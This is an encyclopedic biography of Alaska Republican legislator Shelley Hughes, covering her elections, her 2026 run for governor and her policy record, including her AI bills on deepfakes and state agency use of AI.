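# Shelley Hughes: Alaska legislator and sponsor of artificial intelligence bills

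## Offices, elections and leadership posts

Shelley Hughes is a Republican politician from Palmer, Alaska, who sat in the state House of Representatives from 2012 to January 2017 and then in the state Senate until 14 November 2025. She was Senate majority leader in 2021–2022. In 2024 and 2025 she sponsored two bills on artificial intelligence, SB 177 and SB 2, which covered, among other things, deepfakes (realistic but false images, recordings or videos of a person) and state agencies' use of AI. She left the Senate to run for governor and finished eighth of 17 in the August 2026 primary.

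Alaska's Legislature has 40 representatives, who serve two-year terms, and 20 senators, who serve four-year terms. For her whole career, Hughes represented parts of the Matanuska-Susitna Borough (the Mat-Su), which is north of Anchorage and includes Palmer. Republicans win easily there, so the primary was usually the more serious contest for Hughes, and only one of her legislative primaries was close.

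### Work before politics

Hughes, a native of Canton, Ohio, has lived in Alaska since 1976. She began her career teaching for five years at Mount Bethel Christian School in Hoonah, a small town in the southeast of the state. The Alaska State Legislature's *Shelley Hughes* lists a variety of jobs after that. In Bethel in the mid-1980s, she was a data coordinator and secretary at an alcoholism treatment center and a volunteer newscaster at the local station, KYUK. She then worked for a year at the Fort Yukon school district's resource center. She settled in the Palmer area in 1990, worked as a substitute teacher, and taught on contract at the Mat-Su Pre-Trial Facility and the Palmer Correctional Center from 1998 to 2003. She earned a bachelor's degree in English from the University of Alaska in 2002.

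Her first political job, as an aide to Rep. Carl Gatto, began in December 2003 and lasted just over a year. From October 2005 to November 2011 she was government affairs director at the Alaska Primary Care Association, which represents community health centers. That job involves making an organization's case to legislators and agencies, so Hughes knew the Capitol before she became a legislator. In a 2022 candidate survey included in Ballotpedia's *Shelley Hughes*, she wrote that she had no earlier experience in elected office and "came straight out of the private sector". She was right about elected office, but her account omits the year with Gatto and six years of advocacy.

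### The 2012 appointment and the elections that followed

Gatto died in office on 10 April 2012, and by early May Gov. Sean Parnell, a Republican, had picked Hughes to fill the vacancy. She was already running for the seat, and she thinks that helped because it showed "real interest," as she said years later in the Alaska Beacon's *Alaska Republican Senator Shelley Hughes resigns to pursue gubernatorial campaign*.

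Hughes's House service began in 2012, when Parnell appointed her to finish Gatto's term. Ballotpedia uses that date, but the Alaska State Legislature lists her from 2013, beginning with the 28th Legislature. She ran as the incumbent in the August primary and November general election of 2012, and her first elected term began in January 2013.

The vote totals below come from Ballotpedia, which cites the state as the source of its 2016 general election figures. The percentages for the 2014 and 2016 general elections exclude write-in votes.

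| Year | Contest | Hughes | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | House District 8, Republican primary | 1,813 (71.9%) | Daniel Hamm 709 |
| 2012 | House District 8, general | 6,183 (95.6%) | Write-ins 282 |
| 2014 | House District 11, general | 5,268 (69.8%) | Pete LaFrance (Democrat) 2,275 |
| 2016 | Senate District F, Republican primary | 2,186 (48.1%) | Adam Crum 1,885; Steve St. Clair 475 |
| 2016 | Senate District F, general | 12,284 (72.1%) | Tim Hale (independent) 4,750 |
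| 2020 | Senate District F, general | 14,775 (71.3%) | Jim Cooper (independent) 4,908; Gavin Christiansen (Libertarian) 999; write-ins 29 |
| 2022 | Senate District M, top-four primary | 7,707 (75.7%) | Jim Cooper (Democrat) 2,479 |

Hughes's closest race was the 2016 Senate primary. She beat Crum by 301 votes, fewer than the 475 that went to St. Clair in third place, and won with less than half the total. Former Gov. Parnell, former Lt. Gov. Loren Leman and former Sen. Fred Dyson endorsed her. She won the general election easily. She had no opponent in the Republican primaries of 2014 and 2020. Crum later became state revenue commissioner and ran against her again in 2026.

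The district numbers change because the state redrew its maps, which is also why Hughes ran in both 2020 and 2022 despite having a four-year Senate term. Alaska also had a new election system by 2022. In its top-four primary, all candidates share one ballot regardless of party, and the first four advance to the general election. Only Hughes and Cooper ran in District M that year, so the primary eliminated nobody. In the general election, voters rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first choices, officials drop the last-placed candidate and move those ballots to the voters' next choices, repeating this until someone has a majority. Hughes won in the first round in November 2022, when District M's voters cast 14,850 votes.

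### Caucuses, leadership and committees

Members of each chamber of the Alaska Legislature form a majority caucus, sometimes from both parties, that organizes the chamber and assigns its leadership posts and committee chairs. The party with the most seats therefore does not always run the chamber, as it does in most American legislatures. After the 2024 election, Republicans held 21 of the 40 House seats, but the House majority consisted of 14 Democrats, five independents and two Republicans. Republicans also held 11 of the 20 Senate seats, but a bipartisan coalition ran that chamber under a Republican president, Gary Stevens.

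The Senate president presides over floor sessions and decides which committees a bill must pass through. The majority leader works mainly for the majority caucus, managing its business on the floor and keeping its members together on votes. A minority leader speaks and bargains for the members outside the majority but has no committee chairs to assign.

Republicans elected Hughes majority leader on 19 January 2021, and she held the post for the two years of that Legislature. As a candidate in 2022, she wrote in a Ballotpedia survey that a reading bill and a sexual-crimes bill had stalled while legislators fought over the Permanent Fund dividend (PFD), the yearly payment to residents from the state's oil-wealth fund. Getting bills passed is a majority leader's job, and by her own account she was "a key player" in getting both through before adjournment.

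Hughes chaired the Senate Education Committee at the start of the 2017 session, her first in the Senate. That year she was also vice chair of Labor and Commerce and sat on Resources and Armed Services. At other times in her legislative career, she chaired Judiciary and Transportation committees.

A new bipartisan majority that did not include Hughes took over the Senate in January 2023, with Cathy Giessel, an Anchorage Republican, as majority leader. Some online biographies call Hughes the Senate's minority leader for 2023–2024, but that formal title looks wrong. The Alaska State Legislature gives her leadership title for 2021–2022 but lists her only as "Senator" for 2023–2024. Ballotpedia and KTOO's *Palmer state Sen. Shelley Hughes announces campaign for governor* also name only her majority post, and the KTOO article describes her in 2025 as a member of the all-Republican minority. She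 may well have spoken for that group informally. Her minority status matters more than the title because she introduced both AI bills from the minority, and a minority senator depends on the majority's committee chairs to give a bill a hearing.

### Resignation and succession

Hughes resigned on Friday, 14 November 2025, with more than a year of her term left. She had told the Alaska Beacon in October that she planned to leave early enough for a replacement to be in place when the session opened in January. "I really did feel that my chapter was closing in the Senate," she said. Mike Shower of Wasilla, another member of the Republican minority, had resigned two weeks earlier to run for lieutenant governor and ended up on a rival ticket.

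When an Alaska senator leaves mid-term, district officials of the senator's party nominate candidates, the governor chooses one, and the party's senators must confirm the choice. Hughes expected the nominees to include Rep. Cathy Tilton of Wasilla, who had already filed to run for the seat, and Tilton succeeded her. Hughes had also entered the Legislature by appointment to a seat she was already running for. Tilton then had to defend the seat. She led the District M primary with 3,607 votes, or 42 percent, against 2,678 for the Democrat Patricia Chesbro and 2,290 for two other Republicans combined, according to the unofficial count of 25 August in the Alaska Division of Elections' *Election Summary Report* (2026).

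### The 2026 campaign for governor

Term limits barred Gov. Mike Dunleavy, a Republican, from running again. Hughes launched her campaign for governor in July 2025 at a barn in Palmer, presenting herself as a consensus builder who would accept criticism for budget decisions. KTOO reported that she was the seventh candidate and that all seven were Republicans. By the time she resigned in November, there were 14 candidates. Her running mate was Blake Gettys, a retired Air Force brigadier general.

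A lack of money does not seem to have held Hughes back, at least early on. By 1 February 2026 she had raised $306,510, according to reports to the Alaska Public Offices Commission, the state's campaign finance regulator. Bernadette Wilson, a businesswoman and conservative activist who later led the Republican field, had raised $305,985. Two other Republicans had raised far more. Matt Heilala, a member of the state medical board, had raised about $1.36 million, and former attorney general Treg Taylor had raised about $880,000. One local Republican Party chapter, District 6, endorsed Hughes, Wilson and former Anchorage mayor Dave Bronson at the same time.

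The 18 August primary ballot listed 17 tickets, 12 of them headed by Republicans. Hughes was never in contention for the top four. She was eighth with 5.8 percent of the vote in the first figures in KTOO's *Kreiss-Tomkins, Begich, Wilson and Bronson lead in early governor primary results* (2026), with about 60 percent of precincts reporting. A week later she was still eighth, with 8,153 votes in the Alaska Division of Elections' count.

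| Place | Candidate for governor | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins (Democrat) | 37,006 | 22.52% |
| 2 | Tom Begich (Democrat) | 34,172 | 20.80% |
| 3 | Bernadette Wilson (Republican) | 16,468 | 10.02% |
| 4 | Dave Bronson (Republican) | 13,364 | 8.13% |
| 5 | Treg Taylor (Republican) | 11,928 | 7.26% |
| 6 | Click Bishop (Republican) | 11,527 | 7.02% |
| 7 | Adam Crum (Republican) | 8,922 | 5.43% |
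| 8 | Shelley Hughes (Republican) | 8,776 | 5.34% |

Crum, whom Hughes had beaten by 301 votes in 2016, finished 146 votes ahead of her this time. She would have needed about 4,600 more votes, an increase of half, to overtake Bronson for the last place in the general election. The Republican vote was split among 12 candidates, who together took about 49 percent against 43 percent for the two Democrats. No Republican got more than Wilson's 10 percent. Hughes had won over 70 percent in her own district, but statewide she was one of several conservatives with similar pitches.

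*Peltola leads Sullivan by 8% in final unofficial primary tally* (Sabbatini, 2026) reported that party officials and supporters were now pressing the Republicans to unite behind one candidate. Ranked voting lets a conservative's ballot pass from one Republican to the next, which should in principle make that unnecessary, but some voters rank only one candidate or put someone from the other party second. In KTOO's *Where Alaska races stand after a chaotic end to primary election season* (2026), Eric Stone cited the 2022 U.S. House race, in which two Republicans together outpolled the Democrat in the first round but the Democrat still won.

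The Democrats united when Begich withdrew and endorsed Kreiss-Tomkins, a former state representative, but Bronson stayed in the race. Begich's withdrawal opened a place for Taylor, who had finished fifth. The Public Offices Commission had found fault with Taylor's financial disclosure, and on 31 August Lt. Gov. Nancy Dahlstrom refused to certify him. His running mate, Candi English, then filed for the top of the ticket with Taylor's wife as her running mate. Dahlstrom reversed her decision on 4 September, which put Taylor back in the race. Hughes had finished too low to gain a place through these changes. She endorsed Wilson for the general election, as did President Trump.

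Kreiss-Tomkins won in November with 145,546 votes (51.09 percent), ahead of three Republicans: Wilson with 79,363, Bronson with 38,785 and Taylor with 20,383. He had a majority of first choices, so no further rounds of counting were needed (Bickerton, *Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins Makes History With Alaska Victory*, 2026). State officials certified the results on 23 November (Alaska Beacon, *Alaska Division of Elections certifies 2026 election results*, 2026). Kreiss-Tomkins, who had also campaigned for regulating artificial intelligence, is the first Democrat to win the governorship since Tony Knowles in 1998.

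## Main policy positions and how they fared

Hughes ran for governor largely on ideas she had already pushed in the Legislature, such as a commission to audit state agencies, more school choice and less federal control of Alaska. Few of her own bills on these subjects became law.

### The budget and the Permanent Fund dividend

Alaska's longest-running budget fight is over how much of the Permanent Fund's earnings should go to residents. Under a formula in state law, half of 21 percent of the fund's net income over the past five years is divided among eligible residents. The state paid this "statutory" dividend until 2016, when Gov. Bill Walker vetoed about half the money. The state Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the formula does not bind the Legislature, so legislators now fight over the amount every year. The fund's earnings also pay for much of state government, so a full dividend leaves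 less for services or requires new taxes.

Hughes told a Juneau audience in December 2025 that she would not "promise full statutory PFDs" (Permanent Fund dividends) and that candidates who did were "in la-la land," as Sabbatini reported in *Election 2026*. This was more cautious than her earlier position, as her campaign website, *Solutions over Soundbites*, credits her with supporting the full dividend for nine years "despite political penalties." She still wanted to protect a "fair PFD" in the state constitution, but when an interviewer for Alaska Public Media's *Republican Shelley Hughes leans on record as legislative bridge-builder* (August 2026) asked what would be fair, she gave no figure. She argues that families use the dividend to start small businesses, and that it partly makes up for residents' lack of rights to the oil and minerals under their land. Walker, who also ran in 2026,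 wanted to help close the deficit by ending the program with a final payment of $10,000, as Stone reported in *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program* (2026).

Hughes proposed balancing the budget with a constitutional spending cap, agency audits and a larger tax base. She opposed an income tax because she thinks it would drive people out of the state. She told Sabbatini that she could accept a temporary sales tax as part of a wider plan, since tourists would pay some of it. By August she was saying it was "terrible timing" for any new burden on individuals.

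A sunset commission, modeled on one in Texas, would audit each agency in turn and put its recommendations into a bill. If the Legislature did not act on the bill, the agency would close. Hughes's 2020 bill to create the commission stopped in the Senate State Affairs Committee, and her 2025 version got as far as the Finance Committee.

Hughes estimated that audits could find between $500 million and $1.5 billion in fraud, waste and abuse. The interviewer noted that $1.5 billion was the education department's entire general-purpose state funding, and asked why Dunleavy, a budget hawk, had not found the money in eight years. Hughes pointed to positions that agencies leave unfilled but still fund, and to improper billing in health programs. She said her estimate came from a percentage of state budgets around the country but could not name a source, and she acknowledged that the true figure might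 be $300 million. The commission may still be worth having, but her estimate is weak support for a budget plan.

### Health costs

Hughes, who had worked for an association of community health centers, argued on a panel of legislators in September 2021 that Alaska had the highest drug and treatment costs in the world. She wanted more price transparency and was looking at pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run drug coverage for insurers and negotiate prices with drugmakers and pharmacies. Critics say these companies keep discounts that should reach patients.

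Her bills combined price information with incentive programs, which typically give patients a share of the savings if they choose cheaper care. She withdrew the first in 2019. A second was still in the Senate Labor and Commerce Committee when the 2020 session ended, and a 2025 version never left the Health and Social Services Committee. The approach works only if patients can compare providers, which is difficult in an emergency or in a village with one clinic.

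As a candidate, Hughes also wanted to train able-bodied Medicaid recipients for jobs and move them off the program. She told KTOO that this would lead contractors to bring in fewer workers from other states for large projects.

### Education

Hughes's best claim to a major achievement is the Alaska Reads Act of 2022, which aims to improve reading from kindergarten through third grade. KTOO credits the act to Dunleavy and Tom Begich, then a Democratic state senator. Hughes says it was originally her bill. She says she asked the Senate Education Committee to adopt it as a committee bill so that no single senator would own it, and the Senate passed it unanimously. Some House Republicans were harder to persuade. The text then "got folded into the governor's bill," as she put it in KMXT's *Interview with Shelley Hughes, 2026 gubernatorial candidate* (2026). The two accounts are compatible because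 she meant to give up sole credit. Her campaign website overstates her role when it says that reading reform worked "because Shelley Hughes demanded it."

She then proposed a Math Act on the same model, with proven teaching methods and checks that children have mastered each grade's material. Hughes says she filed it at the end of the 2025 session. The Alaska State Legislature now lists Sen. Robert Myers, a Republican, as the prime sponsor of the math bill, SB 197, and Hughes as a cosponsor. The bill was still in the Senate Education Committee in April 2026.

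Hughes opposed giving districts more state money until results improved, saying only 30 percent of students performed at grade level. The main objection was that districts were already closing schools and cutting programs, which made improvement harder. Hughes replied that falling enrollment explained much of the funding shortage, though she acknowledged that energy and food costs had also risen. Legislators increased school funding in 2025 anyway, overriding Dunleavy's vetoes twice.

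She also wanted to expand charter schools and homeschooling, and had earlier supported accounts that parents could spend on private tuition. Opponents fear that this would drain neighborhood schools. Hughes told Sabbatini that only about 5 percent of families leave, and she argues that the schools they leave improve because of competition and fewer disruptive pupils. She cited data from other states but did not name a study. The accounts for private tuition also face a legal obstacle, since Alaska's constitution forbids spending public funds for the direct benefit of private schools.

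One of her 2025 bills would have required districts to train a volunteer to carry a concealed handgun at school if no employee was available. It never left the Senate Education Committee.

### Energy, farming and fishing

Hughes supported the proposed natural gas pipeline, which many Alaska politicians present as the answer to high energy costs, but told her Juneau audience that "it's not going to give us cheap energy." She said the pipeline would spare the state from expensive imports, but cheap power would also require hydroelectric dams, including the long-proposed Susitna-Watana project. She was open to geothermal plants, coal with lower emissions and small nuclear reactors, and thought the reactors could replace diesel in remote villages. She says she carried the legislation for a reactor pilot project at Eielson Air Force Base, near Fairbanks.

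Hughes expected cheap power to attract mines, factories and data centers, which would pay for much of her fiscal plan. But the construction costs would come before the savings, and she conceded that hydropower had a "big cost up front." The pipeline alone would cost about $44 billion, and as of July 2025 its developer had not said whether it had the investors and customers it needed.

Hughes chaired a state task force on food security whose main recommendation was to create a separate Department of Agriculture. Dunleavy tried to do so by executive order in 2025, but legislators narrowly rejected the order. House and Senate leaders later said they would consider a department if it were proposed in an ordinary bill. Hughes also sponsored a bill to restrict who could own farmland, but it did not get out of the Senate Resources Committee.

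Her toughest language was about bycatch, the fish and other animals that trawlers catch unintentionally. Her website compares trawling to strip mining and suggests penalties of $100,000 per wasted fish in state waters. She was much milder in Kodiak, a major fishing port, where she told KMXT that she wanted management to be "more fair and balanced and science-based."

### The school sports bill

Hughes introduced SB 140 in May 2021, during her first year as majority leader, with fellow Republicans Lora Reinbold and Mike Shower. It would have required schools to designate each team as male, female or coeducational, and limited female teams to students of female biological sex. Students who believed they had lost an opportunity the bill guaranteed could have sued for damages.

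Hughes argued that the bill protected the purpose of Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education. She told the Senate Education Committee that the issue was fair competition and that she accepted everyone. More than 30 former Alaska athletes and coaches signed a letter of support that cited lasting physical differences between transgender and other girls.

However, there was little evidence of a problem in Alaska. Hughes could not name a dominant transgender athlete there, according to the Anchorage Daily News article *Alaska Senate considers bill to limit transgender athletes in school sports* (2022). She said that parents and coaches were worried about what might happen, and that girls were nervous after seeing cases elsewhere. Nattaphon Wangyot, a transgender girl, had run in the 2016 state championships and lost to several other girls, including Tanner Hart, who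 later testified for the bill.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Alaska argued that occasional success by a transgender athlete did not justify excluding all transgender athletes, and that exclusion would harm their mental and physical health. Schools could already set their own policies, and the director of the state's school activities association said few coaches had objected. Begich said the Legislature's lawyers considered the bill unconstitutional. At one hearing, 66 people spoke against the bill and 23 for it, according to Alaska Public Media's *Coaches, officials and athletes denounce proposed ban on transgender students* (2022). Hearings attract people with strong views, so these counts are a poor guide to public opinion.

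The bill reached the Senate floor in May 2022. An amendment to leave the decision to local school boards failed on a 10–10 tie. Senators set the bill aside, and Hughes, the majority leader, won a 12–8 vote on 16 May to bring it back. Opposition within her own party killed the bill the next day, when senators tabled it again, 11–8. Peninsula Clarion's *Senate effectively kills restrictive transgender sports bill* lists five Republicans among the 11, including Natasha von Imhof, who made the motion.

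The state school board adopted a similar limit by regulation in August 2023. The House passed a successor bill, HB 183, by 22–18 in May 2024, but the Senate did not pass it.

### States' rights and the countermand amendment

Hughes's most ambitious proposal was to let states overturn acts of the federal government. As a House member, she led two resolutions in 2016 for a "countermand" amendment to the U.S. Constitution. They relied on Article V, which allows states to demand a convention to propose amendments. No such convention has ever met, and Congress proposed all 27 existing amendments. The plan had four steps:

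1. Thirty-four state legislatures ask Congress for a convention on this amendment alone.
2. The convention, with one vote per state, sends the amendment to the states.
3. Thirty-eight states ratify it.
4. Any legislature can then issue a countermand against a federal law, court decision, executive order, treaty or regulation. If 30 legislatures agree within 18 months, the measure is void. Otherwise it stands.

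In HJR 14, Alaska requested the convention. The resolution's complaints included the federal refusal to allow a road between the remote communities of King Cove and Cold Bay. Hughes told the House that she did not see the federal government as an enemy but thought that "the balance has tipped." She expected states to use the power rarely, because the threat might be enough to make Congress reconsider.

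People usually fear that an Article V convention would go beyond its assigned subject and rewrite other parts of the Constitution. The second resolution, the Alaska Legislature's *Enrolled HCR 4* (2016), tried to prevent this by making Alaska's delegates swear to follow instructions and barring them from voting for any other amendment, but Alaska can bind only its own delegates. Reinbold, a fellow Republican and a critic of federal power herself, said the plan "puts the Constitution at risk" and that voters should change Congress instead. There is also a democratic objection, because the legislatures of the 30 least populous states could cancel a national law or a Supreme Court ruling even though those states have only about a quarter of the country's people.

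The House approved HJR 14 by 24–15, and the Senate approved it by 13–5. HCR 4 passed the House by 25–14 and the Senate by 15–5. Three House Democrats voted for HCR 4 and 12 against, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call*. Alaska was the first state to make this request, which has no effect unless 33 other states make it too. A 2026 resolution, HJR 41, would have withdrawn all of Alaska's requests for conventions, but it stalled in the House Judiciary Committee.

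### Conservative and bridge-builder?

Hughes's campaign presented her as a firm conservative who could build agreement across parties. Her record clearly supports the claim that she is a firm conservative. Besides the sports and handgun bills, she proposed constitutional amendments against abortion and public funding for it in 2020 and 2025. Neither left the Senate Judiciary Committee.

Hughes has also worked with Democrats, mostly on other legislators' bills. In 2019 and 2020 she cosponsored several Democrats' bills that passed, including Begich's law on renewing home insurance and Sen. Scott Kawasaki's extension of the state's suicide prevention council. She says she worked with Rep. Geran Tarr, an Anchorage Democrat, on tougher penalties for sexual assault. As Judiciary chair, she helped lead the 2019 repeal of SB 91, a criminal justice law she had voted for in 2016 and publicly regretted.

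Far fewer laws passed under her own name. One was SB 6 of 2018, which legalized industrial hemp. None of the ten measures she sponsored in 2019–2020 became law, though the pandemic disrupted the 2020 session. Only one of them, on telephone cooperatives, reached the House. All seven of her 2025 bills were still in Senate committees when she resigned.

Hughes cites, as an example of consensus, a bipartisan working group she served on that produced a plan for the state's deficit in 2021. She estimates that 45 to 50 of the 60 legislators liked the plan. But the chairs of the relevant committees did not, so it never got a hearing, even though Hughes was Senate majority leader at the time.

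She had even less influence after 2022, when she chose the all-Republican minority over the Senate's bipartisan majority. Click Bishop, another Republican senator, joined the majority. Hughes may have made her choice on principle, since in 2020 she had cosponsored measures to ban binding caucuses, in which members must vote with their leaders on matters such as the budget.

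## How work on technology and elections led to the AI bills

Hughes approached artificial intelligence (AI) much as she had approached drones a decade earlier, seeking few limits on private industry and specific limits on government. Her AI bills, SB 177 of 2024 and SB 2 of 2025, also dealt with deception in elections, a subject on which she had less of a record.

### The drone task force

When Hughes entered the House, legislators in several states were trying to ban drones. She told Alaska Public Media in 2026 that Scott Kawasaki, a Fairbanks Democrat, had a bill to ban them in Alaska. Hughes thought that a state so dependent on aviation had more to gain from drones than to fear. "There's nothing inherently evil about this piece of equipment," she said. She had used almost the same words about AI in her slides on SB 177.

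On 15 March 2013, Hughes introduced HCR 6, a resolution to create a task force on unmanned aircraft (Alaska Native News, 2013). She had heard from residents worried about spying, according to AviationPros' *Unmanned Aircraft Getting Close Scrutiny From Legislative Task Force*. Hughes (2014) called privacy Alaskans' main concern in a letter asking for a hearing on the bill that came out of the task force.

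Hughes and Sen. Donny Olson co-chaired the Legislative Task Force on Unmanned Aircraft Systems. According to its *Final Report to the Legislature* (2014), the state could either restrict the industry and exempt approved uses, or allow drones generally and add whatever safeguards seemed necessary. The task force chose to allow them. It thought federal rules dealt adequately with safety, and it did not want to duplicate Alaska's existing privacy laws. Alaska Public Media's *Legislators draft drone policy* (2013) noted that trespassing, stalking and spying were already illegal, with or without a drone.

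The task force was stricter with the police, recommending that they get a court order before flying drones over private property to investigate someone. The Legislature included this in HB 255. The task force also suggested that the Department of Administration review how long agencies keep data that drones capture by accident. Ten years later, Hughes's AI bills also dealt with what agencies do with people's data.

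The task force was not neutral. Two of its nine members came from the University of Alaska Fairbanks center that was seeking a federal drone test site, and no member represented a civil liberties group. The Federal Aviation Administration chose the university as one of six test sites in December 2013. Hughes says the Legislature's resolution helped, which is plausible, but the university had made its own application with partners in Oregon and Hawaii.

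Hughes herself linked her earlier work on drones to AI at the first hearing on SB 177, on 1 February 2024. Kawasaki, by then a senator and the committee's chair, asked whether an image altered in Photoshop would count as a deepfake. Hughes replied that the bill should be technology-neutral, covering an act whatever tool someone uses to commit it, according to the minutes (Alaska State Legislature, *Senate State Affairs Standing Committee*, 2024). She recalled that aviation rules had been general when she worked on drones, and suggested that the deepfake definition could include images people alter by hand. She thought the rules for state agencies might need to focus more on generative AI, which infers how to produce its outputs instead of following fixed instructions. HB 255 had likewise set special rules for police drones while general law covered private ones.

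### National groups and advice on state data

By that hearing, Hughes sat on the AI task force of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves state legislators and their staff. The task force also covers cybersecurity and privacy, and was nearly ten years old when Tabin (2024) described its work in *NCSL's AI Task Force Expands Its Reach and Scope*. It showed members what other states were trying. *State Legislation Update* (NCSL, 2024), a task force presentation dated 12 January, counted at least 115 AI bills and resolutions introduced in 2023, of which 27 passed. Alaska released the text of SB 177 the same day. At the hearing, Hughes mentioned that she was on the task force but did not credit it with any part of the bill.

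She was more prominent in the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group. The group began meeting in September 2023 with more than 60 lawmakers, according to Pluribus News. By October 2024 it had over 200, and Hughes was on its steering committee, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024). The forum, a think tank that gets most of its money from the private sector, ran the group's meetings until February 2025. It withdrew after opponents of state AI laws accused it of promoting European-style regulation, which it denied.

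In late 2024, Hughes and Kawasaki signed the group's open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*. The signers wanted strong consumer privacy laws as the basis of AI policy. They also wanted people to know when AI was making an important decision about them, and wanted humans to oversee the systems involved. Hughes's bills applied the last two ideas to state agencies. The letter went further than her bills because consumer privacy laws would also bind private companies.

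Hughes said the Legislature's chief information officer had taught her the importance of "data hygiene," which generally means keeping data accurate and well organized. The officer also told her that departments shared 42 applications on myAlaska, the state's online portal. This was a problem for SB 177, which would have required a person's consent before one agency shared data with another. Hughes said that section would need refining, so the officer's advice seems to have done more to correct the bill than to inspire it.

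### Election security before 2024

Before the AI bills, Hughes worked on election security mostly in committee, on another senator's proposal. Mike Shower was the only sponsor of that bill, SB 39, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2021). He told the Alaska State Legislature's *Senate Finance Committee* (2022) that he wanted the state to check its voter rolls against more databases, track ballots with bar codes, and let voters fix technical mistakes.

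Hughes sat on the Judiciary Committee that took up the bill. Most witnesses at a May 2021 hearing opposed it or had concerns, according to the Alaska State Legislature's *Senate Judiciary Standing Committee* (2021). The ACLU of Alaska warned that extra identity checks for voters would create new data for the state to protect. Leon Jaimes, who sets up such checks for banks and hospitals, advised against naming particular technologies in the law because legislators would have to keep revising it. This is also a good argument for technology-neutral rules, though Hughes did not cite it when she argued for them. Shower replied that his bill was about voter rolls and data protection and had little to do with fraud.

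Hughes usually sided with Shower when the committee voted on amendments in April 2022 (Alaska State Legislature, *Senate Judiciary Standing Committee*, 2022). She voted to keep felony penalties for officials who leak results before the polls close, and to move the deadline for open-source voting software from 2028 to 2024. She also joined Sen. Jesse Kiehl, who often opposed Shower's amendments, in tying election workers' pay to the minimum wage. Without objection, the committee amended the bill to include a list of voters whose data had leaked from the Division of Elections and a policy of checking the rolls for people who had died or were ineligible. The bill died in the Finance Committee.

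She took no clear position on ranked-choice voting in that debate. She asked how soon voters would see results and noted that updates after the polls closed could not influence anyone's vote. In 2026, when Alaska Public Media asked how she would approach a ranked-choice general election, she talked about her experience and her plans for a railroad instead.

In 2025, after the first AI bill, Hughes proposed SB 52, which would have required officials to count all ballots by 11:59 p.m. on election day. She said the deadline would increase voters' confidence, according to Alaska Watchman (2025). The AI bills also aimed to build trust, but through labels on faked images and recordings.

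### Three concerns in one bill

The AI bills combined three concerns that call for different remedies. One was misuse by people Hughes calls "bad actors," such as someone who makes a fake video to ruin an opponent. The law can require that person to label the video and can penalize them if they do not.

Government use of personal data can harm people even when no one intends it. For example, an agency might wrongly refuse someone a license because a system used outdated records. Hughes told Alaska Watchman that she filed SB 177 because agencies had a "vast amount of data" that should be protected in a way that was "as airtight as possible." As remedies, she proposed public information about the systems, human oversight and a way to appeal.

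Hughes also raised the broader issue of public trust in elections. In her slides, she warned that a lack of trust leads to chaos, and at the hearing she worried that people might have to question reality. Labels can alert voters to a particular fake, but they do not help voters trust a genuine recording that a candidate dismisses as fake.

Her list of AI principles covers all three concerns. It begins by distinguishing the tool from the person using it, and continues with technology neutrality, human responsibility, transparency, privacy, data hygiene and the avoidance of unfair bias. *Senate Bill 2* (Hughes and Preston, 2025) presented the same list 15 months later. Her reasoning changed so little that her February 2025 sponsor statement, *SB 2 Artificial Intelligence Act* (Hughes, 2025), still described deepfakes in the 2024 election as a coming danger.

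### The argument for state action

Hughes's argument runs as follows:

1. AI is a tool that nobody can stop, so legislators should encourage good uses and guard against bad ones.
2. Congress is unlikely to agree on rules soon, and state legislatures are "more nimble."
3. Regulating private developers and users of AI would stifle innovation and be "a fool's errand" for a state with few people.
4. Alaska should therefore regulate its own agencies and political deepfakes.

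The first premise is true of the technology as a whole. Hughes told the committee that AI research was almost 75 years old and that people already relied on AI for navigation. Alaska could not have stopped companies elsewhere from developing it. But a state can refuse to use AI, as Michael Gilbert, another Republican candidate for governor, promised to do in 2026. Hughes's bills would have banned some uses by agencies, including social scoring, which means rating people by their behavior.

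Calling AI a tool also works better for deepfakes than for automated decisions, because someone chooses to make a fake video. When software recommends refusing a benefit, responsibility may be divided among the developer, the agency and the employee who accepted the recommendation. Hughes partly dealt with this by requiring human oversight.

She was largely right about Congress. The last major federal privacy law dated from 1998, according to the letter she signed. Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which covers sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes, but it had passed no general AI law by late 2026. Other states moved much faster. According to the letter, 31 states adopted AI laws or resolutions in 2024, and at least 27 passed deepfake laws. Alaska was not listed among the states with deepfake laws. Alaska legislators also considered a resolution, HCR 3,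 to create a task force to study AI, Government Technology reported.

Hughes did not anticipate in her slides that federal politicians would try to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the U.S. Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told advisers to draft a federal law to override them. He told the advisers to exempt rules on how states themselves buy and use AI. Hughes's agency rules would probably have survived such a law, but the order did not exempt rules on political deepfakes.

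The "fool's errand" premise is the weakest because developing AI and using it are separate problems. Alaska has about 740,000 people, so a large AI company could ignore its demands or stop serving it. California and New York, which in 2025 passed laws on developers of the most powerful models, have far more leverage. Even Colorado postponed its broad 2024 law the next year. But an employer in Anchorage cannot easily leave the state to avoid a rule on hiring software. Without regulating any developer, Alaska could have required local businesses to tell people when AI was helping to make decisions about them.

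Her conclusion is a sound starting point. A state of any size controls its agencies and can set conditions when it buys software. The deepfake rules restrict private people, but they apply to whoever spreads the deception, not to the developer. That fits the distinction between tool and actor and resembles the task force's treatment of drones.

### Later remarks on AI

As a candidate for governor, Hughes talked more about AI's benefits. At her campaign launch in July 2025, she said AI could help streamline state operations, KTOO reported. In her reply to *Alaska governor's race survey* (Herz, 2026), she said she had written Alaska's first AI legislation and would use AI to automate routine work. She said this would move employees to more valuable tasks rather than replace them. She promised strict limits on access to data, defined uses for AI systems, and checks on their output.

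Most of her rivals who replied also wanted efficiency with safeguards. Tom Begich promised that AI would not replace state employees and that unions would have a say. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins was more critical of the AI industry, saying it had played down the risks to the public. He supported states that had regulated it, while Hughes's answer was about the state's own use of AI.

She was also willing to use AI in the governor's communications, and would occasionally post AI-generated content on social media, though as "the exception rather than the rule," according to Smith (2026), in *Alaska gubernatorial candidates weigh in on working with the press*. She also favored AI translation for people who do not speak English. Matt Heilala gave a similar answer but added that a person should always review important documents. That is a sensible precaution because translation systems have little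 text to learn from in some of Alaska's many Native languages.

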